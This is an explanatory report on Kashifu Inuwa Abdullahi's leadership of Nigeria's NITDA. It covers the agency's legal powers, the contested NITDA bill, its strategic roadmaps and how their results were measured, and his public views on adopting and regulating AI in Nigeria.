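# Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi's leadership of Nigeria's NITDA and his public statements on AI

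## The agency, his appointment and his second term

Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi is a Nigerian network engineer who has been Director-General, or chief executive, of the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) since August 2019. NITDA is the federal body that implements Nigeria's information technology policy and sets rules and standards for the field. Inuwa, as most Nigerian newspapers call him, has led it under two presidents. He often speaks about how Nigeria should adopt and regulate artificial intelligence, and how much of the underlying data and computing the country should control. Much of the press coverage of him repeats the agency's own releases or comes from admiring columnists.

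### What NITDA may do

The government set up NITDA in 2001, but the agency worked without a statute until April 2007, when the *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007) of Nigeria's National Assembly gave it legal powers. Section 6 makes NITDA responsible for creating a framework for the planning, standardisation, monitoring and regulation of information technology, writing guidelines for electronic government and for networks, advising public and private bodies, and supervising whoever runs the .ng internet domain. Anyone who breaches its guidelines commits an offence, but the Act gives the agency no general power to license companies.

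The Act also does not mention one of NITDA's better-known jobs, clearing government IT projects. Public bodies submit planned projects to NITDA for review before going ahead. NITDA (2021) set out the procedure in its service charter. The closest basis for it in the Act is section 6's broad wording on co-ordination, monitoring and evaluation.

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy makes policy and supervises NITDA. The minister may give the agency general directives, which it must follow. (The Act still defines "Minister" as the one in charge of science and technology.) Two regulators with narrower fields operate alongside NITDA. The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) licenses telecoms operators and approves their equipment, and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) oversees the handling of personal data. A mobile phone company therefore answers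 to the NCC for its licence and to the NDPC for its customers' records, while NITDA's standards apply to its information technology.

NITDA used to regulate data protection. It issued the country's data protection regulation on 25 January 2019, according to the law firm Templars in *Nigeria Data Protection Regulation 2019* (2019). A separate bureau opened on 4 February 2022 under Vincent Olatunji, until then a director at NITDA, and a 2023 Act made it an independent commission, as the former minister Isa Pantami recounts in *The journey towards the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2023). In July 2026, Ojuokaiye reported in *NITDA Hands Over Public Key Infrastructure To NIMC Under New Identity Law* (2026) that NITDA had also begun transferring the public key infrastructure, the system of digital certificates that computers use to verify identities and signatures, to the national identity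 commission.

### From network engineer to Director-General

Inuwa earned a degree in computer science from Abubakar Tafawa Balewa University in Bauchi in 2004. He then worked at Galaxy Backbone, the state company that runs the federal government's networks, first as a network engineer and later as a solutions architect, designing how systems fit together. In 2014 he joined the Central Bank of Nigeria as a technology architect. The bank seconded him to NITDA in 2017, according to Techpoint Africa's *What we know about Kashifu Abdullahi, the new NITDA DG* (2019). There he became technical assistant to Pantami, then its Director-General.

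When President Muhammadu Buhari made Pantami minister of communications, Inuwa, who had been Pantami's assistant, succeeded him as head of NITDA. The presidency announced the appointment on 20 August 2019, with immediate effect. Inuwa was 39 and, according to Daily Trust, the agency's fifth Director-General.

Pantami had recommended Inuwa for the post, according to *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi*, a friendly opinion column in TheCable. The column conceded that people in the industry held Inuwa's age and his closeness to the minister against him, but attributed the criticism to "detractors". The concern about closeness had an institutional basis, because Pantami could now issue directives to Inuwa's agency, and section 11 of the Act allows the president to remove a Director-General on the minister's recommendation. It is hard to separate Inuwa's policy from Pantami's before the minister left office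 in 2023.

### Two announcements of a second term

Buhari renewed the appointment with more than six months of the first term left. At a State House ceremony to launch the National Data Strategy and a policy on government internet domains, he said he had approved a second term "from 2023 to 2027", according to *President Buhari Renews Appointment Of NITDA Boss*, a report by the state broadcaster, Voice of Nigeria. Techeconomy's *Tinubu Stamps Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi’s Reappointment as DG NITDA* places the renewal in January 2023. That date is consistent with the speech, in which Buhari looked back on December 2022, and newspapers were reporting the renewal by 4 February.

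Buhari left office on 29 May 2023, before Inuwa's first term expired in August, so the second term began under a president who had not granted it and who could have replaced Inuwa. On 11 October 2023 President Bola Tinubu's spokesman, Ngelale (2023), announced "new and returning Chief Executives" on "fresh terms" at five bodies under the ministry, with immediate effect. Inuwa and Olatunji kept their posts, while the NCC, the state satellite company and the postal service got new heads.

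Tinubu's announcement approved Inuwa's existing second term but did not extend it. Section 8 of the 2007 Act gives the Director-General a four-year term, renewable for four more years "and no more". If Buhari's renewal and Tinubu's were separate terms, Inuwa would be serving a third, which the law forbids. Techeconomy accordingly treated Tinubu's decision as approval of the same 2023 to 2027 term. The exact end date is unclear, but the Act does not allow Inuwa to stay beyond 2027. Eight years from his first appointment end in August 2027, while a four-year term starting on the day of Tinubu's announcement would end that October.

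He was still Director-General in November 2026. A report in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) describes him speaking in that role at a technology event in Kano, and ThisDay's *Nigerian Youth Must Lead Global Tech Space, Says NITDA DG* (2026) gave him the same title on 6 November.

### The bill to replace the Act

For much of his first term, Inuwa wanted to replace the 2007 Act. In March 2021 he presented a proposal to bring it into line with the government's digital economy policy. A draft leaked in August, and *NITDA’s Amended bill for nigeria’s tech sector shows more licenses, levies* (John, 2021) described its contents. The Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, considered a version of the bill in July 2022 but did not approve it, according to a correction to TechCabal's *FEC considers NITDA bill that seeks to tax and fine Nigerian tech* (2022). The table compares the bill's main provisions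 with the law they would have replaced.

| Matter | 2007 Act | Proposed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | No general power to license companies | Licences for products, service providers and platform providers |
| Levy of 1% of pre-tax profit, for companies with turnover of ₦100 million or more | Telecoms, internet, pension, banking and insurance companies | All companies above the threshold |
| Fine for breaching NITDA's rules | ₦200,000 for a first offence | At least ₦3 million for a person, ₦30 million for a company |
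| Prison for the same breach | One year for a first offence | A year or more; two or more for a company's principal officers |
| Inspection | No power of entry | Power to enter, seize and seal, subject to a court order |
| Accounts of the levy fund | Director-General reports to the board | Director-General reports to the minister |

Under the bill, an online shop with a turnover of ₦150 million and a profit of ₦10 million would owe a levy of ₦100,000. The 2007 Act does not list online shops among the businesses that owe the levy. If the shop did not pay, NITDA would serve a notice adding 2%, and after two more months the debt would grow by about ₦500 a day, doubling in about 200 days. The shop could bear that, but the fine for trading without a licence, ₦30 million, would equal three years of its profit, and each director could face a further fine or prison. The bill did not state the requirements,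 fee or duration of a licence, so the shop could not have worked out beforehand what it would need to get one.

The levy drew much of the anger but was probably the lesser burden. Davidson Oturu, a technology lawyer, told TechCabal that many companies with ₦100 million in turnover have not broken even, but those companies would owe nothing because the levy is on profits. His argument is stronger for firms that make small profits, need all of them to grow, and already pay company income tax and an education tax.

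Oturu also pointed to a contradiction in policy. In October 2022 Buhari signed the Nigeria Startup Act, which offers young companies tax relief and which NITDA officials had helped to write. TechCabal (2022) reported that two months later the National Assembly was inviting comment on a bill that would impose levies and licensing on the same companies. One pillar of NITDA's own roadmap for those years was "developmental regulation", meaning rules that open markets and help an industry grow as well as restrain it. Victoria Manya, who runs the group Advocacy for Policy and Innovation, thought the bill concentrated "too much on regulating to punish, rather than regulating to enable". It is difficult to disagree with her about the licensing sections.

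Telecoms operators worried instead that they would have two regulators. Their association, ALTON, explained its concerns about the bill's definitions in a submission to lawmakers, which *NITDA Bill* (Akintaro, 2023) quotes at length. The bill defined the digital economy as any part of the Nigerian economy "based or driven by digital technologies", and information technology as every technology for creating, storing or exchanging information, including forms "not yet conceived". NITDA would license all operators covered by these definitions and test their infrastructure before use, although the NCC already licensed telecoms companies and approved their equipment. ALTON asked for its members to be left out. Its reading of the bill was sound, but the sweeping definition of information technology was already in the 2007 Act, where it does less harm because no licensing power depends on it.

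Meta, the owner of Facebook, objected that the bill would make people criminally liable for breaching guidelines and circulars, which are not laws. The existing Act already makes it an offence to breach NITDA's guidelines; the bill widened the range of documents covered and multiplied the fine for a company by 150. TechCabal's *Amid intense controversy, the NITDA Bill is pushing its way* (2023) reported this objection and several others. Google joined Meta in opposing the permits. The Computer Professionals Registration Council, itself a statutory body, called the bill a "usurpation" of other agencies' powers. The law firm Babalakin and Co warned of bias because NITDA would supervise government-owned companies while also regulating their private competitors.

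Inuwa defended the change by saying that the law dated from 2007 and needed to keep up with accelerating technology. The agency gave a similar reason in a statement issued after the leak, tying the repeal to the new digital economy policy (Umar, 2021, *NITDA Affirms Stakeholder Engagement on New Bill*). Pantami denied that NITDA would take over the NCC's powers and said the two bodies should work together, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria*. None of this addresses ALTON's objection, which was about what the text would allow NITDA to do, whatever its current leaders intended.

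The bill had trouble in the legislature from the start. Lawmakers gave one day's notice of a public hearing on 23 December 2022. At the hearing, a member of the House of Representatives objected that few of his committee's 36 members had come, that they had no copies of the bill, and that neither Pantami nor Inuwa was present. The Senate committee's chairman replied that NITDA's legal representative would have spoken for the agency anyway, but he then relented and adjourned the hearing indefinitely, according to Techeconomy's *Senators, Reps Clash Over Controversial NITDA Bill* (2022). By 4 January a hashtag calling for the bill's rejection was trending on Nigerian Twitter, Nairametrics reported.

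A later hearing did take place, and in May 2023 the Senate committee recommended passing the bill. *Senate set to pass NITDA bill despite opposition by industry stakeholders* (Akintaro, 2023) reports that the committee counted 31 submissions, 17 in favour and 14 against. The committee added that NITDA's critics were wrong to deny it was a regulator, because section 6 of the 2007 Act already mentions regulation. The section does mention it, but a power to create a framework for regulation is much narrower than a power to issue licences.

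TechCabal found that three of the 17 supporters appeared twice on the list, which leaves 14 supporters and no majority. One of those 14, a charity for mothers and marginalised people, told the reporter it had never heard of the bill. Several opponents thought Pantami was the driving force behind the bill. The lawyer who spoke for Babalakin and Co remembered the minister repeatedly explaining it at the hearing and questioning those who opposed it.

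Buhari left office without signing the NITDA bill. Adesina Sodiya, president of the Nigeria Computer Society, welcomed this and asked for the bill to be withdrawn, according to ThisDay's *How NCS, ALTON, ATCON, Others Stopped the Passage of NITDA Bill* (2023). About a year later, Nda-Isaiah reported in *NITDA Pushes For New Act To Regulate Tech Sector, Levy 1% Tax* that the agency was still pushing for the new Act.

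The ambition then carried over into a broader bill, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, on which the National Assembly held a hearing on 10 November 2025. Bosun Tijani, Pantami's successor as minister, expected the president to sign it within the week. TechCabal described the bill's effect in its title, *NITDA emerges as Nigeria’s digital super-regulator under new bill*. ALTON repeated its earlier objection and asked for a clear line between NITDA and the NCC, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025) reported. NITDA has since complained about overlap too. In September 2026, it called for government regulators to share a single interface to reduce duplication for investors, according to Ojuokaiye (2026) in *NITDA Pushes Single Regulatory Interface To Attract Digital Investment*.

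## The two strategic roadmaps and their results

Since 2021, NITDA has followed two plans of its own, the Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan for 2021 to 2024 (SRAP 1) and a successor for 2024 to 2027 (SRAP 2.0). Inuwa unveiled SRAP 1 on 29 April 2021, during the agency's twentieth anniversary, according to IT Pulse's *Here are the seven pillars of NITDA's 4 year strategic roadmap* (2021). An earlier roadmap had run until 2020, and in his foreword to NITDA's *Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan*, Inuwa credits Pantami with starting the use of such roadmaps.

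As minister, Pantami also told every agency under him to draw up a plan that followed the National Digital Economy Policy and Strategy, which Buhari had unveiled on 28 November 2019. That policy has eight pillars, or broad goals, and NITDA derived the seven pillars of SRAP 1 from them. The table shows both sets alongside the eight pillars of SRAP 2.0, which Oluwole Alao listed on NITDA's website. NITDA itself matched the first two columns, but the match with the third is approximate.

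| 2019 national policy | SRAP 1 | SRAP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental regulation | Developmental regulation | Policy implementation and legal framework |
| Digital literacy and skills | Digital literacy and skills | Digital literacy and talent |
| Solid infrastructure | None | Inclusive access to digital infrastructure and services |
| Service infrastructure | Digital transformation | Inclusive access to digital infrastructure and services |
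| Soft infrastructure | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and digital trust |
| Digital services development and promotion | Digital innovation and entrepreneurship | Innovation and entrepreneurship |
| Digital society and emerging technologies | Emerging technologies | Technology research |
| Indigenous content | Promotion of indigenous content | None |
| None | None | Strategic partnerships |
| None | None | NITDA's own culture and workforce |

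"Solid infrastructure" means broadband networks. SRAP 1 has no pillar for them, presumably because telecoms belong to the NCC.

### From pillar to performance indicator

Each pillar of SRAP 1 has one goal, due by the end of 2024. Each goal has initiatives, which are projects or programmes with an objective and a "desired impact". NITDA divided each initiative into activities with start and end dates, and chose key performance indicators to track progress.

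The digital literacy and skills pillar, whose goal was mass training of Nigerians, included a programme to close the skills gap among IT technicians. Its objective was to train 2,000 artisans to build, maintain and repair equipment, and its desired impact was less waste and longer-lasting machines. A suitable activity would be a repair course, and a suitable indicator would be the number of artisans who finish it. But NITDA could train all 2,000 without making a single computer last longer if the graduates lacked customers or spare parts, so someone would have to track the machines as well as the trainees to measure the programme's impact.

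Apart from the figure of 2,000, the only numbers among the objectives are a target of 95% digital literacy by 2030, which comes from the national policy, and the ten states that NITDA would help with digital transformation. NITDA put the dates and indicators in two appendices, which are missing from the copy that the Nigerian Economic Summit Group, a private-sector policy group, keeps online. In 2021, the consultant Amaka Yvonne Onyemenam wrote in Africa Practice's *What to expect from Nigeria's IT roadmap* that the performance targets were unclear and that outsiders could not see when any initiative began or ended.

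She also complained that NITDA had written the plan without properly consulting anyone outside government, and had gone to Lagos to explain it only after the launch. The agency's account of its method largely supports her complaint. NITDA reviewed official documents, briefed its departments, collected their proposals and held a brainstorming session. Inuwa chaired the steering committee that supervised the work, and its other members were the heads of the departments and units carrying it out.

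AI was a minor item in this plan. The emerging technologies pillar had six initiatives, and NITDA named AI in only one, on creative teaching of science and the arts, alongside subjects such as robotics and quantum computing. The other five covered equipment and training for educational institutions, pilot projects, a framework for centres of excellence, a scheme for graduates on national service and courses for young people. Under digital literacy, NITDA also planned internships to prepare students for its National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. It proposed guidelines for emerging technologies in general but no rules specifically for AI. NITDA evidently thought blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, was more urgent, because it planned a separate framework for it.

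### What SRAP 2.0 changed

Inuwa presented a draft of SRAP 2.0 at a technology summit in Lagos in early 2024. Digital Times Nigeria reported that he showed a QR code so the audience could download the draft and send comments, which partly addressed Onyemenam's complaint about consultation. The government had changed by then, and Inuwa said the draft's pillars matched the ministry's new blueprint, which covers knowledge, policy, infrastructure, innovation and trade.

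The second roadmap added a pillar for research and no longer had a separate one for indigenous content. Its regulation pillar stressed carrying out policy, whereas SRAP 1 had concentrated on writing frameworks and guidelines. Partnerships and the agency's own workforce also became pillars, although both are means to other goals, and NITDA could do well at them without the public noticing.

Two promises had numerical targets. By 2027, 70% of Nigerians would be digitally literate, and Nigeria would be in the top 25% worldwide for research in six technologies: AI, the internet of things (everyday devices that exchange data), robotics, blockchain, drones and additive manufacturing (3D printing). Other commitments were easier to meet. Inuwa told BusinessDay that NITDA would increase its partnerships with computer security response teams by 2025, but he didn't say by how many, so one new partnership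 would have met the commitment.

The first pillar includes two training programmes. The 3 Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT), which the ministry runs with NITDA, trains people for technical jobs and aims to reach three million by the end of 2027. After its pilot phase, Inuwa said it had trained over 30,000 people, according to Tech Economy. Digital Literacy for All, launched in 2024, teaches everyday digital skills. The president has approved a school curriculum for it. Members of the National Youth Service Corps, in which graduates serve for a year, teach market traders and artisans, and a separate strand trains civil servants.

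The agency bases this teaching on its National Digital Literacy Framework. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #76 Digital Literacy As a Precondition* lists the framework's six areas of competence as operating devices, handling information, creating content, collaborating, staying safe and solving problems. The framework also has three levels of proficiency, according to the newspaper Leadership. The 70% target means little without knowing which level counts as literate, because far more people can send a message than can produce a spreadsheet.

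The baseline for digital literacy is also uncertain. Inuwa put it at 50% in 2024, allAfrica reported, and NITDA (2025) gave "approximately 50%" in a workshop report, compared with an average of 85% in developed nations. A reliable baseline would come from testing a representative sample of the population. Nigeria probably had no such test, because in July 2024 a World Bank consultant was still making recommendations for introducing one (Muoneke (2024), in *Adopting a National Digital Literacy Framework & Assessment for Nigeria*). NITDA nevertheless repeated its targets of 70% by 2027 and 95% by 2030 in May 2026, according to Tech Economy's *NITDA* (2026).

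### Who graded the results

Two overall scores exist for SRAP 1. In October 2023, Labaran Saleh, an "IT enthusiast" celebrating Inuwa's reappointment in The Guardian Nigeria's *Kashifu Inuwa*, wrote that the agency had met 64% of its targets, but he gave no source. THISDAY's *NITDA Partners Lagos Business School on Strategic Roadmap Action Plan* (2026) reports that Inuwa said in November 2026 that, by NITDA's own assessment, it had achieved more than 80% of 70 initiatives. Both scores could be right, since SRAP 1 had more than a year to run when Saleh wrote. The total of 70 is puzzling because NITDA gave codes to only 63 initiatives in the published plan. It may have added others after it met stakeholders in December 2021 to adjust the roadmap, a meeting reported in IT Pulse's *NITDA meets stakeholders to review 4 year strategic roadmap and action plan* (2021).

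Inuwa did not defend the 80% score. He said that an organisation that reviews itself can give itself whatever marks it likes, and that "we should not be the one grading ourselves". He was right, and most of what is known about SRAP 1 is NITDA's assessment of itself.

The results for individual projects come from NITDA or its supporters. Open Government Partnership's *Advance Inclusive and Responsible Digital Governance*, a page about a reform that NITDA leads, credits SRAP 1 with over 683 pieces of "digital infrastructure" but does not define the term. It also reports that a smart farming scheme engaged 965 farmers and created over 5,000 jobs, or more than five per farmer, but does not explain where those jobs were.

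Saleh used a broader measure, the share of information and communication technology in the economy, which SRAP 1 aimed to raise. The official statistics he cited show that it rose from 18.44% in the second quarter of 2022 to 19.54% a year later. But the sector includes the telecoms companies, so the increase doesn't show whether NITDA contributed.

For SRAP 2.0, Inuwa brought in Lagos Business School. At a workshop in Abuja on 11 November 2026, the school's Raymond Onuoha presented figures for the past three years and said the next step was to move "from activity to outcomes". The table lists his figures beside illustrative examples of outcomes one might look for, which are not the school's own measures.

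| Activity reported for SRAP 2.0 | A possible outcome to measure |
|---|---|
| 2.8 million people certified in digital skills | How many can use those skills a year later |
| Over 700 startups supported | How many survive, compared with similar firms that had no support |
| $51.2 million mobilised for startups, and a further 100 million (currency not stated) provided | Sales and jobs at the companies funded |
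| 17 regulatory standards and frameworks, including four new cloud documents | How many organisations follow them |
| ₦2.77 trillion of public IT projects reviewed, ₦141 billion saved | Whether the approved systems work and stay within budget |
| Almost 80,000 people trained in cybersecurity | Fewer successful attacks on their employers |

Onuoha's savings figure, about 5% of the value of the projects reviewed, comes closest to an outcome. But if NITDA counts savings as the difference between what a ministry requested and what the agency approved, a padded request produces a larger saving, and the public gains less than the figure suggests. Saleh put savings for Inuwa's first four years at ₦311 billion, from 988 projects. Without knowing the value of those projects, nobody can tell whether the reviews have since become less productive or the requests less padded.

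Lagos Business School is more independent than NITDA's planning department but is not an auditor. NITDA had already engaged the school to research the agency's strategy and write Nigerian case studies for staff training, and the school will help develop the next roadmap in 2027, the year Inuwa's term ends. The school's largest number closely matches one that NITDA had announced three weeks earlier, so it appears to have compiled the agency's training figures without producing its own.

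### 2.8 million certificates and 70% literacy

The earlier number came from a dashboard that NITDA unveiled in October 2026 to track digital literacy training across the country. It showed about 2.76 million "training achievements" (Nnamani, 2026, *Nigeria records 2.7m digital literacy beneficiaries*). That is close to 3MTT's target of three million, but the dashboard records digital literacy training, while 3MTT prepares people for technical jobs.

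According to the Open Government Partnership page, Nigeria had 123 million internet users in 2024, or 55% of the population, which implies about 224 million people. The 70% target is therefore about 157 million people. If half the population, or 112 million, was already digitally literate in 2024, another 45 million had to become literate by 2027. The 2.8 million certificates would cover about 6% of them, even if each went to a different person who lacked the skills before and has them now.

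NITDA's own plan to train 50 million people by 2027 is consistent with this arithmetic. The target comprises 30 million people in the informal economy, 15 million in education and 5 million formal workers. Speakers on a panel with Inuwa put the population at 250 million, so 50 million is exactly the 20% needed to go from half to 70%. However, the plan would reach 70% only if every trainee started without the skills and finished with them, and nobody took two courses.

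The pace is much too slow to reach 50 million by the end of 2027. Lailah Sanusi of Digitalcore, a Nigerian company, told the October workshop that the dashboard had stood at about 707,000 at the start of the year, so it rose by about two million in nine and a half months. At that rate it would show fewer than six million by the end of 2027. Some of the rise may not reflect new training, because only 44 of the 244 organisations approved to use the dashboard had submitted data. Sanusi asked whether the growth came from more training or "more reporting". If many organisations train people and do not report it, the true total is higher than 2.8 million, but it would have to be nearly eighteen times as high to reach 50 million.

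Even a complete count would not measure literacy. Inuwa has described a market trader who takes orders online and has the goods delivered without leaving her stall. If she attended a youth corps session, the dashboard would record one more beneficiary, but only a test or a visit would show whether she could take an order or recognise a fake payment alert the following month. She may also have known how to do both before the session. About 75% of the recorded beneficiaries are under 35, and many people that age have likely used a phone for years. The count would also leave out people who became literate in other ways, such as a neighbour who learned from his children.

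Inuwa accepts much of this. He told the workshop that counting trainees was not "the ultimate measure of national digital literacy" and that NITDA should look at competence and practical use. The remedy is a survey that tests a sample of Nigerians on the framework's six areas every year or two and reports the results by sex and region. Women make up only about a third of the recorded trainees and people with disabilities 0.62%, so a national average could rise while both groups fell further behind. ITEdgeNews (2026) reports that NITDA started work on a national framework for measuring the digital economy in July 2026, after most of SRAP 2.0's term had passed.

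Internet access also limits progress toward the target, and training cannot remove that limit. If 55% of Nigerians were online in 2024, reaching 70% digital literacy requires either about 34 million more internet users or a definition of literacy that includes people who do not use the internet.

### The target for world-class research

The wording of the research target is uncertain. One Nairametrics article gave it as both the "25 percentile" and the "top 25". Among the 193 UN member states, the top 25% ends at about 48th place. The top 25 is a much harder target, while the 25th percentile, read literally, is around 145th place. Inuwa spoke of "the top 25 percent of nations globally" in May 2024, according to allAfrica's *Creates 6 emerging tech centres*, so the top 25% is the best reading. The reports of his announcements do not identify the ranking or give Nigeria's starting position.

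Without them, progress has to be measured by a proxy. One possible proxy is the H-index of a country's research papers, which the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes. A country has an H-index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each. Nigeria ranked 60th of 132 economies on this measure in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023*, so it would have needed to climb to 33rd to enter the top quarter. However, the H-index covers every academic subject and old papers keep counting, so it would respond slowly to a burst of work on drones or AI.

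The overall innovation index is a worse fit because it also covers matters such as credit and regulation. Nigeria's statistical range in the index improved somewhat, from 106th–123rd in WIPO (2024) to 92nd–110th in WIPO (2025), but the two ranges overlap. WIPO also warns that changes in its data and model affect comparisons between years.

NITDA was more specific about the inputs it promised. In May 2024 Inuwa announced $17.5 million for research in the six technologies and a university centre of excellence for each by 2025. According to the same report, he said 40 papers had been published and 20% of them already commercialised. The reporter may have mistaken targets for results, because in 2025 Olubunmi Ajala, the head of NITDA's AI centre, gave a much lower starting point for AI.

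Ajala told TechCabal (*Nigeria jumps from zero to 20 AI compute research papers*) that his staff had found thousands of AI papers by Nigerians but none tied to a Nigerian institution. That is hard to believe given how many universities Nigeria has, and the zero makes more sense as the starting point of a new grant scheme. The ministry launched the scheme in early 2024 with money from NITDA. More than 4,000 researchers applied, and 45 groups of academics and startups won grants of up to ₦5 million, about $3,400, on condition that they published within a year.

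By August 2025 they had produced 20 peer-reviewed papers, two of them in Springer journals. One group trained a computer vision system to spot a disease that destroys tomato crops. Another designed traffic lights that adjust to the flow of cars instead of changing every 60 seconds. This useful work is the clearest research result of SRAP 2.0, but there were fewer than half as many papers as groups, and the papers cover only one of the six technologies. The number of papers also isn't enough to determine Nigeria's world ranking, because other countries are publishing too.

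Inuwa himself named the main obstacle when he told IT Pulse that in Nigeria and Africa "we don't invest in research". *Leadership* called the roadmap's wording "splendid" but thought the plan realistic only if the country spent more on research and development. If all 45 groups received the maximum grant, the AI scheme cost about $153,000, less than 1% of the $17.5 million Inuwa had announced.

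## How he says AI should be adopted and regulated

Both roadmaps included AI as one technology among several, but by September 2026 Inuwa was giving keynotes about it. At an event on technology and social business during the UN General Assembly, he said the debate about AI had to go beyond giving more people access to technology. *UNGA 81* (Ajasa, 2026) reports his three requirements for what he calls inclusive AI.

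Representation means that a system reflects the languages, cultures and values of the people it serves. Access means that they can use it, and agency means that they can understand it, shape it and get value from it. He added that "access must mean agency, not just consumption", which treats access and agency as one, although a person can have access without agency.

He also outlined a four-part national strategy: Connect, Skill, Compute and Create. The government's existing plan to lay about 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable fits Connect, and its 3MTT training programme fits Skill. According to the government's August figures, reported in THISDAY's *FG Canvasses Increased Investment in AI to Drive Digital Economy* (2026), 3MTT had trained more than 125,000 of the 1.87 million people who had registered. That is about 4% of its three-million target.

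The World Bank's similar list of "four Cs" for inclusive growth consists of connectivity, compute, context and competency. Inuwa's list has "Create" instead of "context", so it puts more weight on Nigerians building AI themselves. But all four of his parts are about national capacity, and Nigeria could have the cables, courses, computers and startups without giving the users of a particular system any say in it.

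### A farmer's assistant

Inuwa said that "AI can put expertise within the reach of every Nigerian". His example was an AI assistant for farmers who rarely see an expert. It would interpret weather and soil conditions, diagnose crop problems and help farmers find buyers.

Some evidence supports that promise. KT Press reports that in research by CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, an AI tool recognised the symptoms of cassava disease more accurately than farmers or the advisers who visit them. Cassava is a staple in Nigeria, and a correct diagnosis can save a field. However, such a tool only gives farmers access to AI. They can photograph a leaf and act on the diagnosis, but other people have decided which crops, diseases and languages the tool covers.

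Suppose a woman in Benue State grows cassava and speaks Tiv. To shape an AI assistant that advises her, she would need to be able to question it in Tiv and learn why it recommended pulling up her plants. If the advice was wrong, she would need a way to report the error and a developer with a duty to act on the report. Before any of that, farmers like her would need a say in what the developers build, perhaps through a co-operative with seats on the project's board and the power to delay its launch, which would give them much more influence than a feedback button.

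She would also need some control over her data. KT Press describes Apollo, a company in Zambia that combines satellite images and other data to help farmers without a credit history get loans. A Nigerian lender could use an assistant's records in the same way, which could help or hurt her. AESA's *Rethinking digital inclusion* warns that AI advice tools can reproduce existing inequalities and exclude women in particular or expose them to new harms. Inuwa similarly said in the keynote that AI must not deepen inequality. His definition of inclusive AI is good, but the farming example, as he told it, meets only the easier half of it.

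### The 2% of training data

In November 2026 Inuwa told an audience in Kano that Africa accounts for less than 2% of the data used to train AI models. allAfrica's report of the speech gives no source for the figure and does not define African data. The figure could refer to data produced by Africans, data about Africa, or text in African languages, and these would give very different totals. For example, a Lagos newspaper written in English would count under the first two definitions but not the third.

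The major AI companies do not publish full inventories of their training data, so nobody outside them can calculate Africa's share for the leading models. The figure is best read as a rough statement that Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, supplies far less than a fifth of the data, which is very likely true on any of the three definitions. Raising the share to 5% would not necessarily give Tiv speakers a usable assistant, because the extra data might all be in English or Swahili.

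Some existing Nigerian data is also hard to use. Eleanya (2026), in *Government data silos threaten Nigeria's AI ambitions*, reports that eight major government agencies keep valuable datasets on citizens in separate systems and share little between them. Combining these datasets might help a developer predict demand for clinics, but it would do little for a language model, which needs large amounts of ordinary text and speech. It would also create privacy risks.

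Inuwa wants more Nigerians to help develop language models that reflect the country's languages and circumstances. NITDA pursues this mainly through the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), which the government set up in November 2020. The centre shares a building in Abuja with NITDA's office for digital innovation and has a digital fabrication laboratory, according to *National Centre for AI and Robotics* (2025), an entry in an OECD policy database. It also covers drones and connected devices.

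The centre's best-known product is N-ATLAS, a language model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. The centre developed it with Awarri, a Nigerian company, by further training Llama 3, a model that Meta had released for others to adapt. The government launched N-ATLAS in September 2025. Adapting an existing model was sensible, since training a large one from scratch costs far more. But most of the data behind N-ATLAS was Meta's, which presumably had the same imbalance Inuwa complains about.

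N-ATLAS improves representation for speakers of three large languages, but Nigeria has more than 500, and a Tiv-speaking farmer is no better off. Its value to a Hausa speaker depends on whether it is more useful than the general models already on her phone, which have improved a great deal since Llama 3. A fair test would be to ask N-ATLAS and a leading general model the same farming questions in Hausa, and have Hausa-speaking agronomists mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Download counts would not show which model is better, because developers can download a model, try it once and go back to what they used before.

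### The minister's strategy and the agency's part

Inuwa often speaks for Nigeria on AI, but the ministry is responsible for the national strategy. The ministry published it in September 2025, with NITDA as a key implementing body, according to the OECD database entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). The strategy runs from 2025 to 2029 and has five pillars: infrastructure, an AI ecosystem of talent and partnerships, adoption across the economy, responsible AI, and governance. Its targets include giving AI skills to 70% of young workers, half of them women, and cutting unemployment by five percentage points.

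Inuwa's four parts roughly match the first three pillars. None of the four covers ethics or rules, although a keynote has less room for those than a strategy does.

In its closing pages, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* credits the minister, Bosun Tijani, with conceptualising the document and Olubunmi Ajala, the head of NITDA's AI centre, with "modelling", and lists 151 contributors. Three came from NITDA, seven from Huawei, and five each from Meta and Microsoft. Most of the others came from universities, Nigerian companies and research groups. The list includes no farmers' organisation or trade union, which is a clear gap by Inuwa's standard of agency, though the drafters also took comments from the public, so some farmers may have had a say.

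At a workshop in Abuja on technical standards, Inuwa said that Nigeria had moved from writing AI policy to carrying it out. ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria accelerates digital economy push with e-Governance bill and AI implementation drive* notes that he was representing Tijani, the minister, so the claim was the minister's as much as his own. Tech Economy reported from the same event that the next task in carrying out the policy was to write guidelines and regulatory frameworks.

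### From "new frontier" to guardrails

Under NITDA's principle of developmental regulation, rules should help an industry as well as restrain it, which gives a practical way to judge proposed AI rules. For example, requiring the maker of a farming assistant to publish the tool's error rate for each crop would give honest newcomers a way to prove themselves against larger rivals. But only the larger rivals may be able to pay if NITDA requires a costly permit before anyone can try the tool.

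Inuwa's early remarks on AI were almost entirely about growth and access. In September 2020, a deputy read his speech at a UNESCO workshop on access to information. According to Quick News Africa's *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Access to Information*, he called AI "humanity's new frontier" and promised faster sharing of knowledge. He discussed regulation mainly as a way to widen access to technology.

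NITDA was stricter with social media. In 2022, after the government had ended a seven-month ban on Twitter, the agency issued a code of practice for online platforms. The code required large platforms to register in Nigeria, name a local contact and remove unlawful content when notified of it. It is a mixed precedent for AI. NITDA could act quickly because it wrote the code under the 2007 Act instead of waiting for a new law, but this also meant that a government body could set rules on speech with little involvement from the legislature.

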